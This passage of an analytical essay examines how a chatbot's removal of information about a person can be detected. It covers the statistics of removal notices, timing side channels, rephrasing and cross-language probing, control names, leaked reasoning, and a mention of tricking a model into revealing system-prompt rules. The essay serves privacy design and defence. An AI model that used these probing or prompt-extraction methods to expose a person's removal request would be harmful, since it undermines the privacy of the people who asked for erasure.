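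Outsiders can estimate how much a model's training data contained about a person. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much exposure people, places and organisations had in a model's training data, and found that it closely tracked their popularity on Wikipedia. Wikipedia page views are public, so a reporter could list people whose pages get many views but about whom the model gives short answers. A provider could make the same list before release to find out whom its removals expose.

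Some unlearning methods produce obvious gaps. The method in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) typically returns an empty answer to questions about forgotten content and still answers other questions. This protects the content well. In one example, all six competing methods revealed the province the model was supposed to forget, while the new method returned nothing. But if the subject is famous, adding a standard sentence to the empty answer won't disguise the removal.

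Removing one fact instead of a whole person can restore the cover group, depending on the fact. Most accounts of a footballer's life don't mention a childhood illness, so if the provider removes one, the account still looks like almost every other footballer's. But if the provider removes his two seasons at a particular club, the account jumps from 2014 to 2016 and anyone can see the gap. Only a category rule would hide facts like these, and the model would have to leave the same part out of every footballer's career.

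### The random notice in figures

Suppose a provider shows a notice for 90% of removed subjects and 30% of all others. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3, so one notice raises Pellow's probability of removal only from 0.01% to 0.03%. In a city of a million people with 100 removed subjects, the notice would appear for 90 of them and for about 300,000 other people.

The protection fails if the software makes a new random draw each time someone asks. In five independent draws, 59% of removed subjects (0.9⁵) produce a notice every time, compared with 0.24% of others (0.3⁵). Each notice multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, so five notices multiply it by 243 (3⁵).

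| Independent draws, all showing the notice | Likelihood ratio | Removed subjects left | Others left | Probability of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 90 | About 300,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 243 | 59 | About 2,430 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 35 | About 6 | 86% |

The provider therefore has to make one draw per subject and keep using the result. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) reaches the same conclusion about a tool that Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. The tool adds random errors to a user's true answer once, stores the altered version and bases all later reports on it. The paper calls this reuse "absolutely critical" because anyone who averaged many fresh versions could recover the true answer.

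Their work also relates the random notice to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person. For a removal notice, the limit is on how much a reply can reveal about whether a subject is on the removal list. Under a limit of ε (epsilon), no reply may be more than e^ε times as probable for a subject on the list as for the same subject off it, or vice versa.

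Erlingsson and colleagues explain the idea with a survey method from the 1960s. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive question. On tails they tell the truth, and on heads they let a second coin flip choose the answer. People whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else says it 25% of the time. Each answer is therefore three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

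The 90% and 30% notice gives weaker protection than the coins, even though its ratio is also 3. The notice is missing for 10% of removed subjects and 70% of others, a ratio of 7 in the other direction. ε is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, so it is about 1.9 here and 0 for a notice that always appears. If a user thinks a rumour about a removal is 50% likely to be true, seeing the 90% and 30% notice raises this to 75%, and not seeing it lowers it to 12.5%.

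Fixing the draw still doesn't protect Pellow on the day the provider grants her request. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that storing the random answer gives full protection only if the true answer stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Before the removal, Pellow has a 70% chance of having no notice. If the software makes a new draw for her afterwards, she has a 90% chance of getting one. A notice therefore has a 63% chance of newly appearing on her name, which never happens to anyone without a removal. A user who had saved the earlier reply and saw the new notice would know that her request had been granted. The provider could redraw for everyone with each new version of the model, but five versions would then give users five independent draws, which the fixed draw was meant to prevent.

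A provider has little apparent reason to randomize its notice. Google needed randomness because it wanted to learn totals without learning any one user's answer, but a provider already knows how many removals it has made and can publish the number. If the notice is true for everyone who sees it, the provider can show it to everyone without leaking anything.

### The risk of a stored list

Some systems need a list of what to refuse, and a thief who gets the list has no need to interpret notices. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, turn a forget set into refusal rules in ordinary English without changing the model's weights. The system works as follows:

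1. Software sorts the examples in the forget set into groups with similar meanings.
2. A language model writes one rule describing each group.
3. The system stores each rule with a numerical summary of its group, and the original examples can then be deleted.
4. When a user asks a question, the system compares it with the summaries. If it is far from all of them, the model answers normally.
5. Otherwise, a language model reads the nearest rules, normally three, and decides whether the question matches any of them. If it does, the system refuses.

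The filter works well as a block. With one small model and the largest forget set of invented authors, it refused 92.5% of questions about forgotten authors and only 0.6% of questions about the rest. At those rates, a refusal is also strong evidence that the question is about a forgotten author, with a likelihood ratio of about 154.

The paper's example of a rule covers instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents, which reveals very little. But each rule is meant to match only its own group of questions, so a rule about Pellow would have to read something like "questions about why Ruth Pellow resigned from the school board", which is itself a removal notice. Pan and Wang count readability as an advantage because people can audit the rules, but it would help a thief just as much. In their longest test, the system held 400 rules covering 100 authors.

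They consider the method privacy-friendly because nobody can recover the original examples from the stored rules and summaries. But a thief could read the rules. Someone with only the summaries could still convert a list of local officials' names into the same numerical form and see which came closest to them.

The danger also depends on where the rules are. When a separate filter holds the rules, the model that talks to the user never receives them. In the other version, the system puts the nearest rules into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany a user's question. If a user asked about Pellow and tricked the model into repeating those instructions, they would probably include the rules about her. One of Pan and Wang's comparison methods is even riskier. It lists every removed author by name in the prompt and has the model check whether the question concerns any of them,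 so a single leak would expose everyone.

Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023), in *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, described a system that checks each answer against a file of secrets. The file had to be in plain text, and they warned that such a file would attract attackers. The system in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* also keeps a database of the facts it should withhold. A stolen copy would reveal both why Pellow resigned and that somebody had removed the reason.

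A provider must keep some record of removals, if only to leave the same content out of the next model. But a chatbot that follows a category rule doesn't need that record. The rule contains no names, so the provider could publish it without exposing anyone.

### How uniformity breaks in practice

Researchers often vary the wording of refusals on purpose, as Xiang and colleagues and *CURaTE* do with large pools of templates. Varied wording doesn't hide a removal if the templates appear mainly for removed subjects. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* detects refusals by their meaning as well as by set phrases, and argues that random wording is unlikely to defeat its search. Refusing more broadly might not be enough either, because the edge of the refused area could still be detectable. The paper suggests "behavioural indistinguishability" as a defence, meaning that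 nobody could tell from a model's outputs whether a subject had been forgotten. It leaves building and testing such a defence to others.

Developers have some freedom over the wording. When *Unlearning That Lasts* replaced the trained reply "No idea" with "Don't know that", forgetting was still complete. A developer could therefore try training the model to use whatever phrase it already uses for things it never learned. For a notice, it would be safer to have ordinary software insert a fixed sentence, so the model can't reword it.

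Identical replies can still take different amounts of time. In the tests on invented authors, Pan and Wang's filter took 84 to 87 milliseconds on questions about forgotten authors and only 2 to 7 milliseconds on the rest, because most ordinary questions never reached the slow second check. Internet delays would obscure the difference in a single measurement, but a script could average hundreds. When the researchers sent every question through the second check, the times became nearly equal, at 85 to 88 milliseconds, but the filter also refused 15% to 21% of harmless questions. A provider could probably avoid those refusals by running the slow check on every question and ignoring its result when the quick check had already cleared the question.

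Rephrasing is another way to find differences. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, 88% of the questions on neighbouring subjects drew no refusal in any of ten wordings. Refusals to all ten wordings of a question about Pellow would therefore be much stronger evidence than one refusal. A question can also leave out the name that triggers a filter. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* gives the example of an invented Taiwanese author whose father's job a model was supposed to forget. Models protected by two earlier methods gave the job correctly when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". The safe answers in the paper's example are inconsistent, calling the father an artist in reply to one wording and a chef in reply to the other.

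Asking in another language can change both how much a refusal reveals and how often the model refuses unrelated questions. Pan and Wang tested a simpler filter that refused every question about the forgotten authors in English. With the largest forget set, it refused only 11.5% of them in Portuguese and 6.7% in Chinese. A user who got a refusal in English and an answer in Portuguese would have the content and good evidence that somebody had tried to block it. Their own system handled Portuguese well, but in Chinese it refused 90.7% of questions about forgotten authors and 27.7% of questions about others. A refusal in Chinese therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, unintentionally close to that of the random notice. Anyone who asked in English would still get much stronger evidence.

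A user can also check whether a notice is uniform by asking about people who don't exist. Wang and Song paired each celebrity with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single letter and one that was unrelated. They used these to measure the effect of what models know about famous people, but a reporter could use the same method on Pellow. If "Ruth Pellow" draws the notice and "Ruth Pellew" doesn't, the notice isn't uniform. The same is true if the model replies "I have no record of that person" to the invented names and uses its general refusal only for her. Providers could easily run this test before release.

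If a chatbot uses web search to find and summarise the old newspaper story, the user learns why Pellow resigned, and removing the story from the model has achieved little. Comparing the chatbot's answers with search on and off reveals less about the removal, since search also fills gaps about thousands of obscure people the model never learned about, though the contrast would be striking for a celebrity. If the provider also blocks the story in the chatbot's search results, a user can compare them with those from an ordinary search engine. A category rule would have to cover search results too, and even then it could only stop the chatbot from repeating the story.

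Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users all or part of it. A uniform refusal doesn't hide the removal if the reasoning above it reads "This question matches the rule about Ruth Pellow." In one version of Pan and Wang's system, when a question about the invented authors comes close to a rule, the model writes a verdict on whether the rule applies, followed by an answer "as if no rules existed". Software then replaces a forbidden answer with "I don't know." An interface that displayed the raw text, even for a moment, would reveal both the removal and the content. ChatGPT's half-written answers about David Mayer appeared on screen in much the same way.

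### Telling the requester what was done

With a uniform notice, Pellow also can't tell from the chatbot whether the provider granted her request, because she sees the same message as everyone else. The provider should therefore tell her privately. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to tell people what action they have taken on an erasure request.

A useful letter would contain more than "we have processed your request". Pellow needs to know whether the provider changed the model or only blocked its answers, which products and versions the change covers, and what remains. She could then decide whether to complain to a regulator. An invented example might read:

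> "We have blocked answers about your 2019 resignation in our chatbot. The model still contains the information, but we will leave the article out of our next model's training data. Other users will see only our standard message about people."

The letter lets Pellow contest the result without telling the trustee anything. It also gives her evidence that would be unsafe to include in a public answer, such as the date of the removal and the questions the provider used for testing. She still has to trust the provider's account, because the public replies are designed to look the same whether or not the content was removed. An independent auditor could check a sample of removals, much as judges review the secret exclusions from freedom-of-information law.

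Private disclosure also creates risks. Someone could impersonate Pellow and ask about "my removal request", so the provider has to verify her identity before confirming that a request exists. Anyone who fails the check should get the same reply whether or not a request exists. An employer could also pressure applicants to show any disclosure letters they had received. Providing the letters only through a secure account, not by email, would reduce accidental leaks but wouldn't stop employers from pressuring applicants.

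The person who made the request isn't always the person affected, and a block like the one on Jonathan Zittrain's name may not have followed a request. A provider could tell anyone who proves their identity whether a removal or block affects them. But if a second Ruth Pellow asks why the chatbot won't discuss her, an honest explanation could reveal the first one's request. The provider could tell her that the name is blocked without saying who caused the block, and offer to narrow it so that it no longer covers her.

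This arrangement suits private people and authors, who have the strongest reason to know what happened to their own information or work. It does much less for voters. If a minister gets a story removed, the private letter goes only to the minister, who already knows, and the uniform notice hides the removal from everyone else. The provider would need to disclose the removal publicly or let someone independent examine it.
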